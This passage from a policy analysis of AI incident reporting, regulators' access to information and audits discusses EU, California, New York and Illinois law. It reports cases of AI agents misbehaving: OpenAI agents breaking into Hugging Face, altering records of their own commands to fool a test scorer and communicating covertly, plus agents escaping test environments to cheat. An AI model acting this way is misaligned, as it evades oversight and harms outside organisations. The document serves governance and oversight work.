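| Evidence of the model's role | More than 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning |
| Company's response | Quarantined the prototype, delayed training runs and tightened security |
| Advice to authorities | For example, warn other developers that run similar tests |
| Root cause | Training that rewarded some cheating; tasks with no safe way to give up; agents adopting each other's goals |
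| Related patterns | Unauthorised messages and internet access in May; more cheating and communication as training went on |

The root cause is usually the hardest item to establish. The developer needs the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the harm, and a record of which safeguards failed. The Code's preamble warns that this information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident. The developer therefore has to collect evidence before knowing which evidence it will need.

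OpenAI ran into both problems. One team knew about the messages while others handled the outage, and Hugging Face held its own records of the attack. Rebuilding the server also erased the first message board before the people in charge understood why it mattered. A rule that staff must copy a system before wiping it would have taken little effort to follow and would have preserved any evidence on it.

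### What the laws required

OpenAI has signed the Code, whose incident duties cover a model's whole life, including development. The AI Act is less clear about internal models, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved in the break-in. The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, its first report was due on July 25. If it reported that day and the incident remained unresolved, an update would have been due by August 22.

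The lawmaker who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. That is embarrassing for a system meant to inform regulators early, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the rules. The post came four days before the July 25 reporting deadline, and because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one on time. The AI Office couldn't have fined OpenAI in July anyway, because its power to impose fines began on August 2.

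Agents had already gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal server on June 26. That incident was an outage on one company's internal server, with no known victims outside it, so it probably wasn't serious enough to require a report. If it was, and staff knew by July 5 that the agents were responsible, the deadline would have been earlier: July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. A duty to report near misses like this one promptly might have led somebody to ask questions before the tests went any further.

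In California, whether the incident had to be reported depends almost entirely on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of the $1 billion in damage that would make the harm catastrophic. But the agents had altered some records of their own commands. OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool the test's scorer rather than the company. California could reply that OpenAI also used those records to understand what its agents had done.

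The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure whether models could hack assigned targets, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. California would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" would help the state show this.

Assuming the models were large enough to count as frontier models, a 15-day deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on August 4. If OpenAI didn't discover the deception until July 31, the last day of the outside investigators' first visit, it could argue that the deadline was August 15. The law doesn't specify whether "discovering" an incident means learning that the event happened or recognising that it meets the definition.

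New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force. If they had been, and OpenAI had known enough about the deception by July 20, its reports would have been due on July 23.

### Why companies might stay quiet

OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret, since the victim had already announced it. But if an incident is confined to a company's own systems, nobody outside may notice it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping their test environments to cheat. Many of these cases probably don't meet the legal definitions. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers, to find out how training and working conditions produced the behaviour.

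Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The Code's preamble states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Under New York's law, a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe this provision as the governor's attempt to soften the threat of liability.

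None of these provisions gives a company immunity. In Illinois the report goes directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. Failing to report can also bring a penalty, but only for large developers and if somebody finds out. A company with a borderline case might reasonably decide that not reporting is safer.

Outside investigators feel some of this pressure too, since those who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting researchers in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

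By January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. These summaries will give the public a first, limited indication of how much companies report. A low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that there were few incidents, that the definition was too narrow or that companies did not report all of theirs. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences these reports will have.

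### What aviation suggests

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their accounts to NASA, which removes identifying details and circulates the lessons. NASA can't punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for this protection.

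AI companies could use a similar channel for near misses. An organisation with no enforcement powers would receive the reports and warn other developers, while incidents that caused serious harm would still go to regulators. OpenAI's late-May sighting would have been a good candidate, because other companies train similar agents and could have checked whether theirs were communicating too.

Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a report describing 1,200 agents on a message board would identify its source to anyone in the industry. Pilots also report their own slips, whereas managers who decide to test a dangerous model with reduced safeguards do so deliberately. Waiving penalties for that decision would be too generous. A protected channel for individual employees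 would be closer to the aviation model, though it would overlap with whistleblowing.

In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes rather than relying on confidential reports, and it can demand evidence without an airline's invitation. AI has no comparable body, so the next developer to have an incident like OpenAI's can choose not to invite outsiders to read its transcripts.

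## What the public, regulators and customers each get to see

A developer may share the same finding with regulators, customers and the public in different amounts of detail. A regulator may need the transcripts of a test for dangerous capabilities, while a customer may only need to know which uses to avoid. Publishing the transcripts might help someone make a weapon.

### Following one test result

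Suppose Heron 2's developer runs its 100-question virology test before putting the model on sale in July 2027. The testers use a version without safety training, and it gets 61% right. The company's framework sets a risk tier at 50%, so the company adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, judges the remaining risk acceptable and goes ahead. If the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, its readers would learn roughly this:

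| Reader | What they learn about the test | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety team | Every question and answer, the prompts that worked best, and who disagreed about releasing the model | Nothing |
| AI Office | The score, the method, sample answers, the most revealing transcripts, and the filter's limits | Internal notes, unless it asks; anything national security law requires the company to remove |
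| Outside evaluator | Its own results, from the versions of the model it received | The company's results, unless the company shares them |
| Downstream provider | Weapons work is banned, and the model refuses some biology questions | The score |
| Public | The model passed a risk tier, and the company added safeguards | The questions, the prompts and perhaps the score |

The AI Office gets the fullest copy outside the company. The Code's safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the report to include any transcript that materially helps explain a risk, as well as the random samples. For Heron 2, these transcripts would probably include the model's solutions to the hardest problems. A company can send its report as a public link or through a secure channel that the AI Office chooses, and Heron 2's report needs the secure channel.

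A company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws that bind the company require it. The Code doesn't limit this exception to European laws, so if the US government classified the virology result, an American developer might have to remove it. The AI Office would then lose the part of the report it most needed, and the Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to mark the redaction.

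The company must also tell the AI Office what access its outside evaluators had, or have the evaluators report it themselves. It is better for the evaluators to report it, because a company might describe ten rushed days as generous access.

A firm building a laboratory assistant on Heron 2 has no automatic right to the score. It probably most needs to know how often the filter blocks legitimate questions, since a vaccine researcher who keeps getting refusals will blame the assistant. The firm can ask for that figure under the Code.

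### What officials may ask for and must protect

Signatories hand over the model report without being asked, but officials must justify any request for items from the Model Documentation Form. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act then governs how the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act handle the information, and it protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security.

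Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief could steal, but it could also make Heron 2's report harder for the AI Office to compare with one on a later model. The company has to keep its own records for ten years, so the AI Office could request the data again.

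Officials bound by these confidentiality duties can still issue warnings. For example, the AI Office could tell health agencies that a new model makes some virology work easier, but not give them the transcripts. The Commission and EU countries can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with those regulators protects it adequately.

Source code has stronger protection. Under Article 74, national authorities can see a high-risk system's code only if they give reasons for the request, need the code to judge whether the system complies, and have found tests and documents insufficient.

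Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that these rules favour companies. The Act doesn't define "strictly necessary", and he expects companies to claim trade secrecy with little proof, leaving regulators to fight for access before they can start work. He was writing in July 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so this was mostly a prediction. The risk of such disputes is less of a concern for model reports, which signatories to the Code have already agreed to provide, than for the hiring tool's technical file or a developer that hasn't signed.

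In February 2025 the EU's highest court rejected a blanket claim of secrecy by a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain the logic of an automated decision to the person affected. According to Gauci's summary of the ruling, courts and authorities, not the company, must weigh each secrecy claim against the right to the information. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim. If they fail, the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting. That seems a good rule, because companies currently have little incentive to justify their claims quickly.

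### What developers can leave out in public

The Code requires companies to publish a summary of their framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company could argue that publication wasn't necessary. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model report if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. A published summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, and the company can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

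California's duty to publish is firmer, because Heron 2's developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results whether or not it thinks the public needs them. SB 53 allows the developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

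A useful explanation for a redaction might be "We removed two paragraphs on the prompts that raised the virology score, because they could help people get around our filter." Readers would learn much more from this than from "Redacted for safety," because they would know that such prompts exist and could ask the AI Office or an evaluator whether the filter stops them.

The duty to explain redactions has a large gap. SB 53 requires only summaries, so the developer can leave the 61% score out of its summary and owe no explanation, because it has redacted nothing. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. So the developer could probably omit the score, but it would be taking a legal risk if it wrote that Heron 2 gives no meaningful help with virology.

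SB 53 also doesn't give any official a routine right to read the unredacted version. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have let state officials see unredacted safety protocols on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). California could copy that provision without disclosing anything more to the public.

### Reasons for withholding, and narrower remedies

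Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for withholding information. Maienza explains in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI company's advantage often comes more from how it trains its systems than from their source code, so a detailed training record can be worth stealing. Regulators and courts can instead be given restricted access. European competition cases use confidentiality rings, in which a few named people may read the evidence but not share it. A regulator can also read sensitive files in a secure room without taking a copy.

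Restricted access is harder to arrange for customers. The firm building the laboratory assistant may also train its own models, and once its engineers know how Heron 2 was made, they can't forget it. A contract can forbid them from using the knowledge, but the developer would struggle to prove a breach. There is no complete remedy, so the developer should tell such customers about test results and known faults but keep the training methods to itself.

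Disclosure can also weaken security, because an account of how a filter works can help people defeat it. The company can usually report what the filter is supposed to stop and how often it failed in tests without describing how it works. A regulator's archive is also a target for spies, who would try hard to get in if the AI Office stored every frontier developer's most dangerous transcripts in one place.

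Under the AI Act, police and border agencies that develop certain high-risk systems themselves keep the technical documentation on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it there or obtain a copy. The AI Office could treat the few worst transcripts in a model report similarly. Its staff would have to travel and would find it harder to compare companies, but that seems acceptable for a small amount of material.

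American companies also object to compelled speech, as xAI did in its First Amendment challenge to California's training-data law. Redaction doesn't answer this objection, because the company doesn't want to make the statement at all. Legislators can make a disclosure law easier to defend by requiring facts, such as a score and how the testers obtained it, and letting the company add its interpretation. They can also require a confidential report, which doesn't force the company to address the public. But if a court strikes down a duty to publish, the public will get only what companies volunteer.

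The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure makes staff less candid. An engineer who thinks Heron 2's filter is too weak may say so only in conversation, because an internal note could end up in court. Existing protections for incident reports don't help her much, because they don't keep internal notes out of a lawsuit.

Legal privilege can protect confidential communications with lawyers, so a company could route its safety debates through its legal department, but then fewer engineers might see them. Lawmakers could instead create a new privilege for safety notes. The tobacco cases are a strong argument against a broad one, since much of the evidence about what tobacco companies knew came out through lawsuits. It would probably be better to require a short signed record of each release decision, including any dissent, and accept that some of the discussion behind it will never be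 written down.

Finally, a published finding may help someone do harm. For most test results, the company can publish the conclusion and withhold the method, because a malicious reader gains little from knowing that Heron 2 scored 61% and much more from seeing the prompts. But sometimes the conclusion itself helps an attacker, because people search harder for something once they know it exists. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in cryptography at the end of 2026.

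### The cryptography findings

Anthropic had published earlier findings of this kind in detail. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. Publication also let outsiders check the work, though the AES result was harder to verify. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone could run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the secret keys.

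The later findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

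By then the public had already had a confusing week. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack was unrelated to the secret findings. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) cited private disclosures from AI companies and urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US bodies said separately that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

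The two official messages are compatible. Replacing cryptography takes a long time, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so an organisation may need to start now even if nobody can break its encryption yet. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027. The government could have avoided some of the alarm by putting the urgency and the reassurance in one announcement.

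*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions that show some readers of the advisory knew more than others. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed but couldn't give all the details, and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common types of encryption. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda worked from the NSA's wording. He reasoned that the attack probably ran on ordinary computers, because a quantum method wouldn't be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, which the advisory didn't mention. He concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were likely broken or much weaker than people had thought.

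Nobody has confirmed his conclusion, but an adversary's experts could have followed the same reasoning. People who issue a partial warning should assume that specialists will work out more than it states. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the federal government had named the affected standards or made clear whether the findings weakened them or broke them completely. Non-specialists had to guess, and rumours spread that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

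The companies were right to keep the method secret. A software firm can often fix a bug before anyone publishes it, but a weakness in the mathematics remains until everyone has replaced the affected system. Withholding the names of the standards is more debatable, because an organisation with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first. The general advice to adopt post-quantum methods does give it somewhere to start.

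Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess and fix a problem, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. If others are likely to find the same weakness, secrecy only gives defenders more time to respond, and it is justified only if they use that time.

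That makes cryptography an easier case than biology. Defenders have replacement methods, so the companies could publish their findings once most people have switched, though the joint statement sets no date. Heron 2's virology transcripts might never become safe to publish, because nobody can replace the human body as they can a cryptographic method. A company that withholds biological findings should schedule regular reviews of that decision, or the material will stay secret by default.

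Outside experts also need access to the companies' write-ups to judge whether the findings are correct. The companies could publish a hash of the write-ups now, but that would only let people confirm later that the text hadn't changed.

The joint statement mentions reporting to the US government but to no other government. The findings came from unreleased models, so the Code didn't yet require a model report on them. If those models go on sale in the EU, the AI Office should receive any results that bear on the risk of cyberattacks, unless American national security law requires the companies to remove those results.

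### One long document or several shorter ones

In 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains the thinking behind such reporting. Wallace works for the organisation, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it.

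Allison-Hope and Wallace consider information material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision. Investors decide where to put money, governments what to regulate, and campaigners which harms to take up, so no single report will satisfy them all. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on a regular schedule and in a standard format, so that readers can compare one company or year with another.

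This approach produces very different reports on Heron 2 for different readers. An investor might want to know that the new filter has cost the company sales to drug makers, or that a failure could bring lawsuits. A biosecurity official deciding whether to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders needs to know which laboratory steps the model makes easier. The 61% score wouldn't help either of them much, though it would interest a researcher comparing models.

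This approach has a weakness, because the company usually chooses which readers to write for. If it writes mainly for investors, it could leave out a danger to the public that is unlikely to cost the company money. Allison-Hope and Wallace reply that a company's prospects depend on its relations with society, citing the backlash against data centres. Their argument works for harms people can see and trace to a company. But a small chance that a model would help someone make a pathogen might not affect the share price until after the harm was done.

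With a single long document, every reader can see what the others see. A buyer who read only the launch page for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would have missed the weak refusal results in its system card. But system cards can exceed 200 pages, and few customers will read one to find the paragraph that matters to them. With several shorter documents, readers can find what they need, but the company can emphasise good news in one and hide bad news in another.

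Developers could get most of both benefits by keeping one full record and numbering its findings. If the virology result were finding 14, the public summary, the customer's notice and the AI Office's report could all use that number, and each could state what kind of detail it left out. A reader who saw the public summary skip from 13 to 15 could then ask about finding 14. This would add little work, because developers have to produce most of these documents anyway.

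Someone still has to compare the public report with the full one. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer over a misleading public report but doesn't automatically receive the full version. That goes to the AI Office, which doesn't enforce California's law. The Office could share what it knows with the Attorney General if they had a suitable confidentiality agreement, but Article 78 refers to regulators of other countries, and it isn't clear that a US state would qualify.

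## Checking that the documents are true

Suppose Heron 2 goes on sale in July 2027 with four faults in its documents:

- The technical file gives the training compute as 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company used 2 × 10^26.
- The model report gives the virology score as 45%, below the company's 50% risk tier, but the model got 61%.
- The safety framework promises that a person reviews every change the model makes to the training code, but staff skip the review in busy weeks.
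- The account of the release decision leaves out an objection from the head of biosecurity.

Hashes and signatures only show whether someone altered a file after the company saved it, so they wouldn't reveal these faults. To find them, someone has to compare the documents with other records, test the model, or talk to the people who were there.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a company's documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order corrections under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model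 in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

Demanding documents is the best way to catch the false compute figure. The company has a motive to lie because 8 × 10^25 is below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and it has to repeat the figure in Europe to keep its story consistent. If Heron 2's chips ran at the same speed and power as Heron 1's, the real training run took about 5.8 million chip-days and 200,000 megawatt-hours. The false figure implies 2.3 million chip-days and 81,000 megawatt-hours. The company could change both numbers on the form to match, but it would have more trouble altering the electricity bills, which come from another company. An official who doubted the figure could ask to see them. The Act allows fines for false answers to such a request, so repeating the lie would be a new risk for the company.

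The false virology score is harder to catch this way, because the company could have falsified the test logs too. The AI Office would have to run the test itself on a version of Heron 2 without safety training. If it used 100 new questions of the same difficulty, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two results:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.14

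The actual 16-point gap would be barely detectable. Officials would learn much more by rerunning the original questions, since they could check each answer the company had marked wrong to see whether the model now gets it right.

If officials got a higher score from the model than the company did, that would show that the company's report understated the model's ability, through either dishonesty or weak testing. A lower score would prove very little, because the officials might have written worse prompts.

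The Office can't do this for every claim. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The Code's safety chapter was written with 5 to 15 providers in mind, which would leave about two to seven people for each.

The Office can get some help from people who notice problems before it does. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The firm that built a laboratory assistant on Heron 2 might discover within a week that the model's filter blocks far more legitimate questions than the documentation claims, and could report this through the downstream channel.

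Checks on high-risk systems such as the hiring tool depend mostly on national authorities, and many countries have been slow to set these up. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The high-risk duties have been postponed, which gives the other countries more time.

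### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the requests as less simple than their title suggests. He found the Office very cooperative before August. It now expects companies to have checked whether their models present systemic risk, written the required documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties under Article 55.

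Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. It also sent questions about copyright compliance to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

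Anyone can see that a public summary is missing, but only a regulator can require the company to explain why. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine it for not answering.

In August Virkkunen wouldn't say which providers had received the safety questions. She said not all of them had, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. In October she told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those asked, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

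OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. The EU AI Office sent the two companies its requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The number of incidents is useful because officials can compare it with the incident reports each company has filed. If a company counts six serious incidents in its reply but reported only two at the time,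 it needs to explain the difference.

The same newsletter describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, both of which Heron 2's developer would have lied about.

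Lawyers disagree about how far the Office's powers extend. The incidents involved models that had escaped from tests, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers them at all. The question also affects Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

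The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, expressed no such doubt on September 11. He told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall makes little sense for a model that is still inside the company. An order to fix the test environment would be more useful.

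The Office may also run out of time to punish an old lie. Draft procedural rules from October would give it five years to impose a fine, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If an engineer revealed the truth about Heron 2's compute figure after six years, and nobody had started investigating it by then, the Office could be unable to fine the company, even though the company would still have to keep the file.

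### What an audit could find

An auditor with access to the company's systems could discover that staff skip their reviews of Heron 2's changes to the training code. The auditor could list the changes, look for a reviewer's approval on each, and ask engineers what happens in a busy week. An electricity bill or a virology test would not reveal the skipped reviews.

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent third party audit the safety practices behind their frontier models every year from January 2028, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Practices are the right thing to audit, because a company can have an excellent safety framework and ignore it. But how much an auditor finds will depend on what the company lets it see.

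Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves. The table shows how the levels apply to the false promise about reviewing code.

| Level | What it involves | What an auditor might find at Heron's developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; mainly about one system | A written review policy, which looks fine |
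| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the whole organisation | Changes with no reviewer's approval, and engineers who admit they were too busy |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; not yet feasible | Approvals that staff added afterwards |
| 4 | Able to rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | A complete set of forged approvals |

Level 1 matched the industry's best practice when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers start at level 1 and that the leading ones aim to reach level 2 soon. Level 2 seems the minimum Illinois should expect, because a level 1 auditor could conclude that everything at Heron's developer was in order.

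The two highest levels need methods that nobody has yet developed. Until those methods exist, a company that is determined to lie and careful about it can fool even a good auditor. An audit report should therefore state its level on the first page, or readers may take "we found no problems" to mean more than it does.

Auditors would need to interview staff and see a lot of sensitive material, including the model's internals, its training processes, and records of governance and compute allocation. To protect secrets, a company could show some of this material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already make similar arrangements with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

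Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor, rather than the company, to choose how to measure. If Heron's developer picked the month the auditor examined, it would pick a quiet one. The company should be able to correct factual errors in the auditor's draft, but not to influence its conclusions.

They suggest giving the full report to the board, the executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. For readers outside the company, the most useful part would probably be a list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get. This list would show how much the auditor had to take on trust, and the company could hardly claim that it contained trade secrets.

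### Who the auditors are, and who pays them

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. For example, each large developer could pay a levy into a fund run by the state, which would then assign the auditors.

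The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved its accounts for years. In response, the United States created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish those that did poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

People from METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions are among the paper's many authors, and these organisations could all gain work or influence if audits become common. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and few people outside these organisations know enough to write it. But policymakers should get a second opinion on how much auditing is worth its cost.

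There are too few auditors partly because the work requires a combination of skills that people rarely have. An accountant knows how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but not how to get the best virology answers out of a model, and a virologist may know neither. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations share an audit, and that an accreditation programme certify people at different levels and in different specialities. They also call for legal protection for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith.

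The small size of the field also makes independence harder to achieve. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Such moves are to be expected with so few experts. Requiring a two-year wait before people move between AI companies and the organizations that check them would protect independence, but it would also make some of the best-qualified people unavailable during that time. It would make sense to start with a narrower rule, under which nobody may audit a company they worked for in the past two years or join one they have just audited.

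### False statements under SB 53

California has no audit requirement, so SB 53 relies on penalties and whistleblowers. The law bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

The developer would probably break the first rule if it repeated the false virology score in its public report. The broken promise about code review is a less obvious case, because the managers who wrote the framework could argue that they acted in good faith if they believed that staff reviewed every change. But SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its framework, whatever its managers believed, so the state could still sue over the skipped reviews.

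Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and only against large developers. The penalty for each violation depends on how serious it is and can't exceed $1 million. SB 53 also forbids small frontier developers to lie about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty if they do.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation isn't much of a deterrent on its own for a company this size. Suppose Heron's developer has revenue of $2 billion, and reporting the true virology score would delay the launch and cost it $30 million. Even if California were certain to find out, the maximum fine for one violation would be a thirtieth of what the company gained by lying. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, or $60 million here, so lying would pay only if the company thought it had less than an even chance of being caught. California could count several violations, and the company would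 also have to consider customers, investors and other lawsuits.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53 when it released its latest models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, but the group says OpenAI did not publish them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

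If OpenAI made that commitment in its framework, the commitment has legal force under SB 53. A dispute of this kind would then depend on exactly what the company promised and whether its system cards contain enough to count as an assessment. Outsiders can compare a company's promises with its publications without special access. They can tell when a document is missing, but they can't tell whether a published one is false, and they can't impose penalties.

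The Attorney General did sue OpenAI two months later, on November 16, but over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state can use unfair competition law to sue over breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

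The complaint shows that a company's published statements can later be used against it. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", while the state calls it "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet decided who is right.

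If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, which would reveal more than most audits. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company that expects one has a reason to publish vaguer assurances. "We monitor our tests appropriately" is much harder to disprove than "we monitor our tests constantly". SB 53 could counter this only if California insisted that companies' frameworks be specific.

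### People inside the company

The missing objection from Heron's head of biosecurity is the hardest of the four faults for an outsider to find. If she made it in a meeting, there may be no document to request, so she or a colleague would have to tell someone.

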